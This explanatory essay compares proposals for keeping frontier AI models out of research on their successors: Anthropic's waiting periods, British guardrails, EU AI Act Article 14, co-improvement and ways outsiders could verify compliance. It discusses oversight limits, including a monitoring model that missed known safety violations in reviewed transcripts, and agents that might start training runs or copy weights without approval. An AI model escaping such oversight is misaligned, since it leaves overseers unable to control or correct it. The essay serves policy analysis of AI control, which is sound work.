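On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (those at the leading edge of capability) until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that sets a new level of capability, it will wait 14 days before letting that model help improve the abilities of its successors. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the period at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it.

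A delay and an approval requirement both keep a new model out of research on its successor for a while, which gives people time to test the model. If nobody makes a decision, the approval requirement continues to keep the model out, while the delay expires and allows it to join the research even if no one has examined it.

One advantage of a delay over approval is that it doesn't depend on the judgement of a reviewer, who may be tired and approve too quickly. How useful a delay is depends on how quickly testers find faults. Suppose they find half of a new model's serious faults in the first 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on. They would then find 28% of the faults during a 14-day delay, 75% during a 60-day delay and 87.5% during a 90-day delay. Finding a fault helps only if someone then has the authority to keep the model out of research for longer.

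Anthropic's pretraining delay is closer to an approval requirement. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The training run therefore needs approval, but the approval comes from the company that wants to train the model. The pause on releases protects customers and the public from misuse, but an unreleased model can still help build its successor.

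Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modelled how much the waiting periods would slow progress if they applied to every new model. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

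In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. That estimate is probably slightly low. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants longer ones. Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines a takeoff over six more generations of Claude, for which the waits would total 84 days.

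### The British proposal

The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand on the same day. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the principle that people must always retain control over AI systems. It also sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good.

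Burnham was relying on a letter dated 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced models. Its central judgement is that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it calls this highly uncertain (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The institute also knows of no method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

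In August 2026, AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, compared with less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a model, according to the summary in Inc. Russia (2026). But if models produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other models, which could miss safety violations. In the institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra missed known violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning of the model under review.

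Much of the institute's data comes from the companies themselves. It also acknowledges that shortages of computing power or training data, or models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

The British principle is weaker than the Beijing line because it requires only that people be able to step in. They could stop a training run that is going badly, but the run could begin without their consent. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham has also called for human control "at every level" of AI development. An agreement could turn that into an approval rule if it specified which decisions need human approval.

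### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a law on human oversight. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The overseer must be in a position to:

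- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article mostly gives people the power to intervene. It requires approval beforehand only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

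Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postpones it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with it.

Even then, Article 14 will not require human approval to build the next frontier model. Building a successor inside a laboratory is not one of the listed high-risk uses, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but do not require a person to approve each step in training.

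Another part of the Act does deal with systems that change themselves. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, so one approval can cover a series of self-modifications.

### Improvement by people and AI together

In December 2025, the Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster proposed in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that laboratories build AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement, which they consider dangerous and still some way off. The collaboration would range from finding problems and proposing ideas to running experiments and analysing errors. They argue that this would be faster as well as safer, because people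 and AI have complementary skills and would improve together. People would also keep steering the research and understanding its results.

Co-improvement comes closer to the Beijing statement's demand for human assistance than an approval screen does. Someone who helped design an experiment can judge the result better than someone who sees only a score. Co-improvement also avoids a conflict between safety and speed, at least while people can still contribute.

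That condition may not last. One researcher whom OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. If a laboratory includes people because they make research faster, it has a reason to leave them out once they make it slower. An approval rule would still apply then, when it would matter most. The proposal also sets no threshold that a company could violate. A company can describe almost any mix of human and machine work as collaboration, and an outsider could not tell from the number of people on a project whether they could have changed its direction.

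### Those who want binding rules

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, responded with recommendations that include preparing verification measures with China. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

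In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders to let the government set enforceable standards, with mandatory independent audits. It argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. Anthropic's waiting period is also voluntary, and the company can end it whenever it likes.

Amodei also wants a binding law that would let the government block the sale of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk, as well as its internal training or use. This is a veto, so work continues unless an official objects, whereas an approval rule would make work wait until an official agreed. A veto requires fewer decisions, but it depends on the government finding out in time. The AI Security Institute warns that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release.

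Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that American rules would be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects safe development to take many years longer than the US lead over China allows. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

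### Those who see a brake on competition

President Trump has dismissed international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a priority. In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused an Anthropic co-founder of using fear-mongering to seek "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged the company's concern sincere. But a rule proposed in good faith can still keep competitors out, so the company's sincerity doesn't settle Sacks's objection.

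Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, adds that the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects laboratories with large legal departments to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would not have to comply at first. If it caught up, it would have to follow rules that its rivals had helped to shape.

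How much an approval rule harms competitiveness depends on who must follow it. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which is between a sixth and a third of that lead. The US would lose serious ground if China did not slow down, but much less if both countries did and each could verify the other's compliance.

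### What an outsider could check

Each rule leaves some things that records could settle and others that would remain a matter of judgement:

| Rule | What records could show | What would still be disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | whether an agent can start a training run or copy weights without approval | which changes count as improvement |
| Waiting period | when training ended and which projects used the model | whether a project aims at safety or capability |
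| British guardrails | incident reports and results of outside tests | whether people could step in soon enough |
| Article 14 | whether a stop control works and overseers have training | whether overseers would notice a fault |
| Co-improvement | which people worked on a project | whether their contribution gave them control |
| No binding rule | whatever the company publishes | nearly everything else |

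Outsiders rarely see such records. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic's prospectus provides one partial check, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. This is evidence that a delay happened, but not that it improved anything.

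Independent evaluators can see more. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. But the published report is redacted. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic could not share the full version because it was commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

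Evaluators who work inside a company might avoid this problem, since they can read records that the company will not publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised these evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Zvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully delivered it, partly to protect trade secrets.

Regulators could check some things without learning a company's secrets. A company could give a regulator a digital fingerprint of each new model's weights, which discloses nothing about how the model works, along with the date training ended and the name of the person who approved its use in research. An inspector with access to the company's computers could later compare the fingerprints with the models in use and find any that had started research early or without approval. The inspector would still have to rely on the company to register every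 model.
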